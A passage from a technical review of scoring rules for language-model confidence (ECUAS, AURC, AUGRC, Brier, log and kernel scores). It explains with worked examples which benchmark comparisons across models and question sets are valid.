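ECUAS uses the same weights for every question, although a wrong dose of medicine matters more than a wrong answer to an algebra exercise. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) assigns a separate error cost L to each of 15,000 questions. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and refusing an answerable question loses a fixed amount C. The best policy is to answer when the probability of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). If the scores are rescaled so that a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, a refusal costs γ = (1 + C)/(1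 + L). With the default C = 2, γ is 0.5 for a question with L = 5 and 0.1 for one with L = 29.

These costs change which system looks better. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 only 61%, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the benchmark's overall measure, at 0.735 against 0.730. GPT-5 refused 80% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the questions were of that kind, probably far more than in ordinary use, so the comparison depends on the mix of questions as well as on the costs. Lei and colleagues used language models to judge how serious each error would be, and people checked a selection of the judgements. The scoring still depends on a value judgement, although they have made that judgement more detailed.

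### A wrong answer at confidence 1

With n = 0, a wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 has an infinite cost, because u is 0 and −ln u is unbounded. One such answer makes the average infinite. Models output a confidence of 1.0 often enough for this to be a practical problem. With n = 1, the cost is at most 2.

The usual remedy is to cap the confidence just below 1 before computing the score, but the choice of cap strongly affects the result. The penalty for a wrong answer at the cap is 6.9 if the cap is 0.999 and 16.1 if it is 1 − 10⁻⁷. With the higher cap, six such answers among 455 questions would add 0.21 to the average score, more than the difference in average score between Flash Lite's sequence and stated probabilities.

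Estienne and colleagues' results imply a cap somewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 27 wrong answers when it stated its confidence, and its ECUAS of 0.503 works out at about 8 per wrong answer. That is more than the cost of a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.999, so some of the stated confidences must have been at or very near 1. The paper mentions no cap, and the only safeguard it describes is for uncertainties that are too high. The overview of erikernst4's *callm*, the repository for the paper's code, lists ECUAS for any n and the cost at a fixed γ but doesn't mention a cap either. Anyone comparing new results with the published ones will need to look for it in the code that computes the metric.

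Capping the confidence at 1 − ε has the same effect on the score, apart from a constant, as leaving out users with γ below ε. A cap of 0.999 therefore restricts the score to users for whom a wrong answer is at most as bad as 1,000 rejections. The capped score is still proper, and a developer can choose the cap by considering the most demanding realistic user.

### When ranking is enough

Only the order of the confidences matters to a developer who tunes the threshold on labelled answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) takes this approach and reports the excess AURC together with the target calibration error, which measures how far the error rate at a tuned threshold is from the target rate. If the developer aims for 5% wrong among accepted answers and gets 8% on new questions, the error at that target is 0.03. Averaging this error over a range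 of targets directly tests whether the developer gets the intended error rates, whether or not the confidences can be read as probabilities.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, defend ranking for a different reason. Proper scoring rules mix ranking with calibration, so a method can improve its score through better calibration while its ranking gets worse. Traub and colleagues also want a measure that works for any confidence score, including those not meant as probabilities, such as entropy.

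They object to how AURC weights errors. A wrong answer ranked first raises the selective risk at every coverage, especially where few answers are accepted. Among 455 answers, it adds 6.7/455 = 0.015 to the AURC, about ten times as much as a wrong answer in the middle. For Flash Lite, whose AURC is 0.025, one mislabelled answer at the top could account for more than half of the score.

Traub and colleagues found such a case in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC, because of a few confident errors among its 446 wrong answers. The pictures it got confidently wrong were ambiguous or mislabelled. Excess and normalised AURC are calculated from AURC, so they have the same problem.

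Their replacement is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). At each coverage, it takes the number of wrong answers that the user accepts as a share of all answers, including the rejected ones. The weight of a wrong answer then falls steadily with its rank, so first place counts only about twice as much as the middle. The area follows from two standard measures:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²

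Twice the AUGRC is the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC in tests on six image datasets, the top three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of them. The rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test data, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for generated text, although labels for such text are at least as unreliable.

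The formula also lets us check Flash Lite without the doubtful AURC code. Calculated from the published accuracies and AUROCs, the AUGRC is 0.018 for sequence probability and 0.020 for stated probability. This reverses the AURC order, but the two methods are still close. The large difference in ECUAS therefore comes from the confidence values and the weight that n = 0 places on confident errors.

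The two groups disagree because they make different assumptions about who sets the threshold. AUGRC suits a developer who can tune the threshold on labelled answers, and ECUAS suits a user who has to rely on the stated confidence as given. A developer who is unsure which applies can compute ECUAS on the raw confidences, then again after fitting an order-preserving correction on separate labelled answers. The drop in cost is the amount that recalibration can remove, and the remaining cost reflects the answers and their ranking.

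## Which classification scores carry over, and which results may be compared

ECUAS is recent, and most published results use older scores. Most classification scores can be applied unchanged to generated text once every answer has a confidence and a correctness label. Wang and colleagues argue that the Brier score and the ECE do not work for open questions, but the obstacles they list, such as unlimited answers and varied wordings, only make the confidence and the label harder to obtain.

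| Score | What it needs | Does generated text supply it? | What it then measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, full distribution | Probability of the correct class | Only for one wording of the reference, from token probabilities | How readily the model writes that wording |
| Brier score, full distribution | Probability of every class | An estimate, from repeated samples | How the model spreads its answers over classes |
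| Log score, confidence alone | Confidence and label | Yes | Calibration and discrimination on the system's own answers, with heavy penalties for confident errors |
| Brier score, confidence alone | Confidence and label | Yes | Calibration and discrimination on the system's own answers |
| Calibration error | Confidence and label | Yes | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
| AUROC | Confidence and label, with both right and wrong answers | Yes | Ranking of the system's own answers |
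| AURC | Confidence and label | Yes | Error rate and ranking together |
| ECUAS | Confidence, label and number of classes | Yes, assuming infinitely many classes | Cost to users who accept or reject answers |

Readers can't always tell from a score's name which version a paper reports. Suppose a system gives a single answer with a confidence of 0.6, and the answer is wrong. The Brier score of the confidence alone is 0.36. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a study of forecasting questions, starts from the Brier score over all possible answers and assigns a probability of 0 to every answer the model did not name. The penalty is then 0.36 for the wrong answer plus 1 for the missing right one, or 1.36. For a right answer, both versions give 0.16. The second version is the same as ECUAS with n = 1, which therefore equals the error rate plus the Brier score of the confidence.

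*WorldReasoner* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, also records only the chosen answer and its confidence. If a multiple-choice answer is wrong, its log score uses one minus the confidence as the probability of the right option. With four options and a confidence of 0.6, the right option is credited with the whole remaining 0.4, although that 0.4 should be split among three options. This makes it a log score of the confidence alone, which is not comparable with a classifier's log score.

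### A Brier score from repeated samples

Estienne and colleagues state that the scores on the full distribution cannot be computed for generative systems. This is true of a system that returns one answer with one confidence, but a user who can rerun the model can estimate one of them. If y is the correct class, the Brier score over classes is

Brier score = (1 − q_y)² + Σ qₖ² over the wrong classes = 1 − 2q_y + Σ qₖ² over all classes

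Here q_y is the probability that a generated answer matches the reference, and the last sum is the probability that two separately generated answers match each other. We can estimate both from samples.

Suppose ten answers fall into classes of 6, 3 and 1, and the largest class is correct. The share of answers that match the reference is 0.6. Of the 45 pairs of answers, 15 + 3 = 18 agree, a share of 0.4. The estimated score is therefore 1 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. Summing the squares of the observed class shares instead would give 0.46 for the last term and 0.26 for the score. This method gives scores that are too high on average because it counts each answer as agreeing with itself.

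The estimate also equals the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong plus the share in which both are wrong and agree, which are 6/45 and 3/45 in the example. Two answers per question are therefore enough for an estimate. A question contributes 0 if either answer is right, 1 if both are wrong and differ, and 2 if both are wrong and agree. The value for a single question is not very informative, but the average over a large test set is an unbiased estimate of the model's Brier score.

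#### Kernel scores

Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, use a more general family to which this score belongs. A kernel k(a, b) is a measure of how similar two outputs are. The kernel score is

kernel score = average of k(output, another output) − 2 × average of k(output, reference)

If k is 1 for two answers in the same class and 0 otherwise, the kernel score equals the Brier score minus 1, which is −0.8 in the example. The kernel score is proper and requires only samples from the model and one reference answer per question. Gruber (2024) explains in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* that such scores are useful because a generative model may provide only samples from a distribution that nobody can write down.

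The first term needs no reference answer, so its negative can serve as a measure of uncertainty, which the researchers call predictive kernel entropy. They converted the answers into vectors to measure how similar they were. On the question sets CoQA and TriviaQA, kernel entropy predicted performance better than the existing methods they compared it with. It requires only samples, so it can also be used with models that return only text. Like semantic entropy, it describes the question rather than the candidate answer.

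A similarity measure is a valid kernel only if the weighted sum of similarities over all pairs is never negative, for any set of answers and any weights, positive or negative. Proper classes always meet this condition, but the looser test of sameness that matched "1998" with two contradictory full dates does not. Weights of −2 for the year and 1 for each date give a total of −2. The score can then give a lower penalty to a model that does not reproduce the reference frequencies. Suppose the reference is "1998" in 40% of such cases and each full date in 30%. A model that reproduces these frequencies has an expected penalty of 0.18 on the Brier scale, while one that always writes "1998" has a penalty of 0.

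For numerical answers, researchers can replace similarity with distance. The energy score is the average distance from a sample to the reference, minus half the average distance between two samples. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) uses an unbiased version that, like the estimate above, averages over distinct pairs. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) describes the energy score as one of the kernel scores, which can be evaluated using only samples.

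Suppose the right year is 1912, and a model writes 1912 six times and 1913 four times. The energy score is 0.40 − 0.27 = 0.13. If the four wrong answers are 1950 instead, the energy score rises to 5.1. The Brier score over classes is 0.27 in both cases, because it ignores how far a wrong answer is from the right year.

None of these scores evaluates the confidence a user sees. If a system samples ten answers but reports the probability of "True" as its confidence, replacing that confidence with a random number would not change the sample-based Brier score. The score also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. If the correct class has a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.32 when the remaining 0.4 is all on one wrong class and 0.24 when it is split equally between two. This difference does not matter to a user deciding whether to accept the leading answer.

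### Why the log score is harder to estimate

When the full distribution is available, the log score is easier to compute than the Brier score because it depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred, whereas the Brier score requires the probability of every outcome. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the log score is the only strictly proper score with this property, and that this is the main reason language models are trained with it.

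A user with token probabilities can therefore calculate a log score by feeding the reference answer to the model. For the question about Australia's capital, "Canberra" has a sequence probability of 0.22 and a penalty of −ln 0.22 = 1.51. The whole class of correct wordings has a probability of 0.55 and a penalty of 0.60. The extra 0.91 penalises the model for sometimes writing a full sentence. Unless the user sums over this class, the calculation gives only an upper bound on the penalty.

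The Brier score is infeasible to compute over strings, so Shao and colleagues apply it at each token, where the vocabulary is a complete list of outcomes. This provides a usable training objective, but it evaluates predictions of the next token, not of the answer.

Estimating the probabilities from samples does not solve the problem for the log score. If the correct class has a probability of 0.2, ten samples all miss it 11% of the time, and the estimated penalty is −ln 0, which is infinite. Replacing the zero with a small number makes the penalty finite but arbitrary. The penalty is 3.0 if that number is 0.05 and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

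No formula gives an unbiased estimate of the logarithmic score from a fixed number of samples. With n samples, the expected value of any finite estimate is a polynomial in the class probabilities of degree at most n, and the logarithm is not a polynomial. The Brier score is a polynomial of degree two, so two samples are enough to estimate it without bias.

### Asking for several answers at once

A model can also supply part of the distribution directly by listing several answers with a probability for each. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, had AI agents forecast 330 news events from January to March 2026 in this way. The questions came without options. An agent could name up to five outcomes, with probabilities adding up to at most 1, and a language model checked whether any of them matched what happened. The score was

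1 − Σ (p − 1 if the outcome is correct, p otherwise)²

where the sum includes the correct outcome even if the agent left it out, with p = 0. A certain and correct forecast scores 1, declining to forecast scores 0, and a certain but wrong forecast scores −1.

In the researchers' worked example, the Seattle Seahawks win the 2026 Super Bowl. An agent that gave them 0.55, the Chiefs 0.25 and the 49ers 0.10 scores 0.725. An agent that gave the Chiefs 0.55, the Bills 0.20, the Seahawks 0.15 and the 49ers 0.10 scores −0.075, although its list contains the winner.

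Goel and colleagues prove that an agent gets the highest expected score by reporting its probabilities honestly, even if its list of outcomes is incomplete. If π is the true probability of each listed outcome and p is the reported one, the expected score is Σ π² − Σ (p − π)², which is highest when every p equals π. Leaving out unlikely outcomes lowers the expected score only slightly. An outcome with a true probability of 0.05 adds only 0.0025, so five well-chosen outcomes can score nearly as well as a complete distribution. The proof requires the listed outcomes to be distinct, so it would not apply if an agent listed both "1998" and "1 October 1998".

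GPT 5.5 had the best results of the five agents, with 25% of its leading forecasts correct, but it gave a wrong outcome a probability of at least 0.5 in 27.4% of its incorrect final forecasts. The agents built on open-weight models scored below 0 in their standard set-ups, so making no forecasts would have scored higher. The method allows a full-distribution score for open questions, but that score relies only on the model's stated probabilities.

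### Losing the baseline

A raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline. For classifiers, Estienne and colleagues divide each score by the score of a baseline that ignores the input and always outputs the label frequencies in the test data. A normalised score of 1 means the system is no better than this baseline.

Their results for GPT-2 on AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories, show how normalisation helps compare a system with guessing. The normalised log score on the full distribution was 0.814, clearly better than guessing. Normalised ECUAS with n = 0 was 1.005, so the system was slightly worse than the guesser under that weighting for a user who accepts or rejects the answers.

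The two scores can differ this much because the full log score rewards probabilities that such a user never sees. Suppose a classifier always narrows four equally common categories to two and gives each of them 0.5. Its log score is half the guesser's, but its chosen answer is right only half the time, and its ECUAS with n = 0 is 0.94. Miscalibration also worsened GPT-2's scores, and recalibration lowered its log score to 0.535 and its ECUAS to 0.711.

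Normalisation is even more informative when one label is rare. On FVCAUS, a test of whether two recordings have the same speaker, one system made 3.9 times as many errors as a guesser that always chose the more common label, although its calibration error (0.018) and AUROC (0.906) both looked good. After recalibration, it made 0.013 times as many errors as the guesser.

Open questions have no list of labels, so a guesser can't be built from label frequencies. One of the two remaining substitutes is a user who rejects everything, whose cost under ECUAS is always 1. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, 7 of Estienne and colleagues' 21 combinations of model and method had a cost above 1 with n = 0. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 87% of its answers right when it also stated its confidence, but its cost was 1.059 because it gave some wrong answers very high confidence.

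The other substitute is the benchmark already used for TriviaQA, a constant confidence equal to the system's own accuracy, which is harder to beat. On MMLU, only 3 of the 21 combinations beat this constant with n = 0. These were the two Qwen models and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all using sequence probability. However, this gives each system its own baseline, and a system that makes more errors has an easier one. Dividing by the baseline tests the value of the confidences, but we cannot use it to rank systems that give different answers.

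### The number of classes

ECUAS for a classifier also depends on the number of classes, K. A confidence of 0.55 is barely better than a coin toss between two classes but means much more among a hundred. With n = 1, the cost of one answer at that confidence is:

| Number of classes | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1.43 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 1.34 |
| Infinitely many | 0.20 | 1.30 |

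Estienne and colleagues treat the limit as a good approximation above about 16 classes, and the table supports this. The approximation is poor for yes-or-no questions. A system that tosses a coin and states a confidence of 0.5 has a cost of 1 with K = 2, the same as rejecting everything, but a cost of 0.75 in the limit, which makes it appear useful. This happens because the limit removes the baseline for guessing that the correct value of K provides.

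This affects the MMLU results. The test has four options, but the published ECUAS with n = 1 equals the error rate plus the Brier score, as it does only in the limit. With four classes, provided that no confidence is below 0.25, the score would be

(published ECUAS − 0.5 × error rate) / 0.5625

The adjustment can change a close ranking. Qwen3.5 9B with stated probabilities has a published score of 0.441, slightly better than the 0.446 of GLM-4.6V-Flash with sequence probabilities. With K = 4, the scores would be about 0.58 and 0.56, which would put GLM ahead. When two methods give the same answers, their error rates are equal, so the adjustment cannot change their order.

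### When two systems give different answers

Estienne and colleagues propose that nobody should use the AUROC, calibration error, Brier score or log score of the confidence to rank systems unless the systems' candidate answers are identical. For example, over ten questions, system A is right nine times and always states a confidence of 0.9. System B is right five times, with a confidence of 0.9, and wrong five times, with a confidence of 0.1. B gets the better AUROC, Brier score and log score, even though A answers more questions correctly.

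| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score of the confidence | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| ECUAS, n = 1 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Cost at γ = 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Cost at γ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

B scores better than A on AUROC and the Brier score because its confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. But B has far fewer right answers, which neither measure takes into account. ECUAS does, and A scores better on it.

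ECUAS does not determine which system is better for every user, though. Someone with γ between 0.1 and 0.2 accepts all of A's answers, at an average cost of 0.1. The same user accepts only the correct half of B's answers and rejects the rest, at a lower average cost of γ/2. Below γ = 0.1 the two systems have the same average cost, and above 0.2 A has the lower average cost. B's better confidences therefore outweigh its errors only for users in this narrow range.

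Adding the error rate to the Brier score gives a sound combined measure, but adding it to a published log score does not. The log-score sum has the flaw that Damani and colleagues found in rewards based on the log score. An answer with honestly reported confidence would need a probability of about 0.65 of being right to score better than a deliberately nonsensical answer with a confidence of 0.

#### The argument for the rule and an objection

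The rule against comparing AUROCs across models predates ECUAS. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) made the same argument for image classifiers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Because each model makes different mistakes, each AUROC is computed on a different classification problem.

*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) takes the opposite view of AUROC in general, arguing that it can safely be compared between data sets because, unlike accuracy, it does not depend on how common each outcome is. AUROC does have this property, but that does not make it comparable between two systems, which also differ in which answers are wrong and how easy those errors are to detect.

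Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gets six right with a confidence of 0.9, two wrong with 0.2 and two wrong with 0.9, so its AUROC is 0.75. A better version also gets the two low-confidence questions right, with a confidence of 0.9, and is otherwise unchanged. Its AUROC falls to 0.50 because the two remaining errors have the same confidence as the correct answers.

A similar reversal occurred in Estienne and colleagues' classification results. GPT-2, prompted with four examples, labelled the sentiment of sentences in the SST-2 set. Before recalibration it made almost exactly as many errors as the guesser, yet its AUROC was 0.944. Recalibration cut the errors by more than three quarters, but the AUROC fell to 0.831. Choosing by AUROC would therefore have selected the version that was no better than guessing. One likely explanation is that the original model gave almost every sentence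 the same label. If that label was "positive", higher confidence on positive sentences would be enough to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

The distortion depends on how much the answers differ. If two systems give the same answers to 98% of the questions, the other 2% can change the gap between their Brier scores by at most 0.02. A larger gap must come partly from differences in confidence on the shared answers. Researchers who publish two Brier scores could therefore also report the share of questions on which the answers differ.

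### Calibration errors on a leaderboard

Publishing calibration errors for many models side by side is still common. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives accuracy and calibration error for more than 50 entries on 2,500 expert-level questions, and ranks the entries by accuracy alone. Each model outputs its own confidence, another model (o3-mini) marks the answers, and the calibration error is a root mean square.

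The top entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points, and the bottom entry has an accuracy of 2.7% and an error of 89 points. A model that stated about 93% confidence on every question would have an error of about 38 points at the top entry's accuracy and 90 points at the bottom entry's. The two models could therefore express the same constant confidence and differ only in how often they are right, so we can't conclude from these figures that the top model is much better at judging its own answers.

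Two entries with almost equal accuracy allow a better comparison. One has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20 points, and the other has 46.4% and 51 points. The average stated confidence cannot differ from the accuracy by more than the calibration error, so the first model's average is at most about 67%. The second model's figures are consistent with a confidence of 97% on every answer. If the confidences were constant at 67% and 97%, a user with γ = 0.1 who trusted them would reject every answer from the first model, at a cost of 0.1, and accept every answer from the second, at a cost of 0.54.

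Even here, the calibration error does not reveal whether either model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since a constant confidence of 46.5% would have an error of 0. For this reason the leaderboard does not determine ECUAS, although it does limit the possible values. The Brier score is at least the square of the calibration error, and it exceeds that square by at most about accuracy × error rate. With n = 1, the ranges are:

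| Accuracy | Calibration error | Possible ECUAS, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 54.8% | 39 points | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| 46.5% | 20 points | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| 46.4% | 51 points | 0.80 to 1.04 |

The most accurate of these models could therefore be more or less useful than the second most accurate, depending on how well each model's confidences rank its answers. Publishing the Brier score as well would show which is more useful.

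The choice of questions also inflates the calibration errors. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 100 wrong. On a test of only those 100 questions, it would have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0. The effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions, and weaker for later models that make different mistakes. High calibration errors on this test are evidence of overconfidence on questions chosen to be difficult for models, but they probably overstate overconfidence on ordinary questions.

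### MMLU and TriviaQA side by side

Estienne and colleagues ran the same seven models and three methods on MMLU and TriviaQA. MMLU answers are single letters, so they have no alternative wordings and need no judge. The table gives the AUROC for the two methods that score the same answers.

| Model | TriviaQA, sequence | TriviaQA, "True" | MMLU, sequence | MMLU, "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.922 | 0.877 | 0.824 | 0.494 |
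| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.840 | 0.526 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.924 | 0.432 | 0.809 | 0.502 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.541 | 0.505 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.891 | 0.881 | 0.816 | 0.527 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.855 | 0.813 | 0.726 | 0.547 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.729 | 0.700 | 0.622 | 0.523 |

The two methods can validly be compared for the same model on the same question set. Sequence probability ranked the answers better in 13 of 14 cases. On MMLU, the probability of "True" was close to useless for every model, although it worked well for most of them on TriviaQA. The paper does not explain this difference. The MMLU prompt gave the proposed answer as a bare letter after the list of options, which may have been harder to judge than a name.

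The lower AUROCs on multiple-choice questions do not establish that sequence probability works less well on them, because the questions and the errors are different. Comparisons of calibration error have the same limitation. If alternative wordings were the main reason for poor calibration, sequence probability should be better calibrated on MMLU. It was for the Qwen models, whose calibration errors were 0.030 and 0.046 on MMLU and 0.221 and 0.164 on TriviaQA. But four of the other five models had higher calibration errors on MMLU, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was almost the same on both, so removing the wording problem does not guarantee good calibration.

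Comparing the order of the methods across the two sets is safer. With n = 0, sequence probability had a lower cost than the probability of "True" for six of the seven models on TriviaQA and for all seven on MMLU. With n = 1, the method that was better on TriviaQA was also better on MMLU for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results support choosing between the two methods separately for each model, at least when the models answer without reasoning.

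Stated probabilities are harder to compare with other scores, because the prompt used to elicit them also changes the answers. Ministral's error rate on MMLU was 0.327 with that prompt and 0.372 without it. Comparing its AUROC of 0.565 for stated probability with its AUROC of 0.541 for sequence probability therefore breaks the researchers' own rule, even though both systems use the same model.

### Comparisons that hold

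A comparison is valid if everything that affects the score, other than the thing under test, is the same. For generated text, this allows the following:

- Several confidence scores for the same answers. Every confidence-only measure in the table of scores is suitable, as are AURC and ECUAS. To include stated probabilities, the researcher can fix the answer first and ask for the confidence in a separate message.
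- Two models judging one set of answers. The probability of "True" is available for any proposed answer, so both models can assess the answers of a third, and their AUROCs then refer to the same errors.
- One system before and after a recalibration that leaves the answers unchanged. AUROC will not change if the order is preserved, so the Brier score, the calibration error and ECUAS are the measures to look at.
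- Systems with different answers to the same questions. ECUAS, AURC and the cost at a fixed γ all take the answers into account. For ECUAS, n, the number of classes and any cap on confidence must also be the same.
- Detection of a property that does not depend on the system's answer, such as whether a question has an answer at all. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* accepts AUROC across models in similar cases, where every model faces the same labels.
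- Different question sets, if the comparison concerns the order of methods and not the values of their scores.

All of these also require the same labeller. Replacing automatic labels with human ones lowered Ministral's error rate on TriviaQA by 0.13, more than the gap between many pairs of models. Results from different papers rarely meet these conditions, even when both are called a "Brier score on TriviaQA". The most useful thing a paper can publish is therefore a file with each question, answer, confidence and label, so that others can compute any of these scores under matching conditions.
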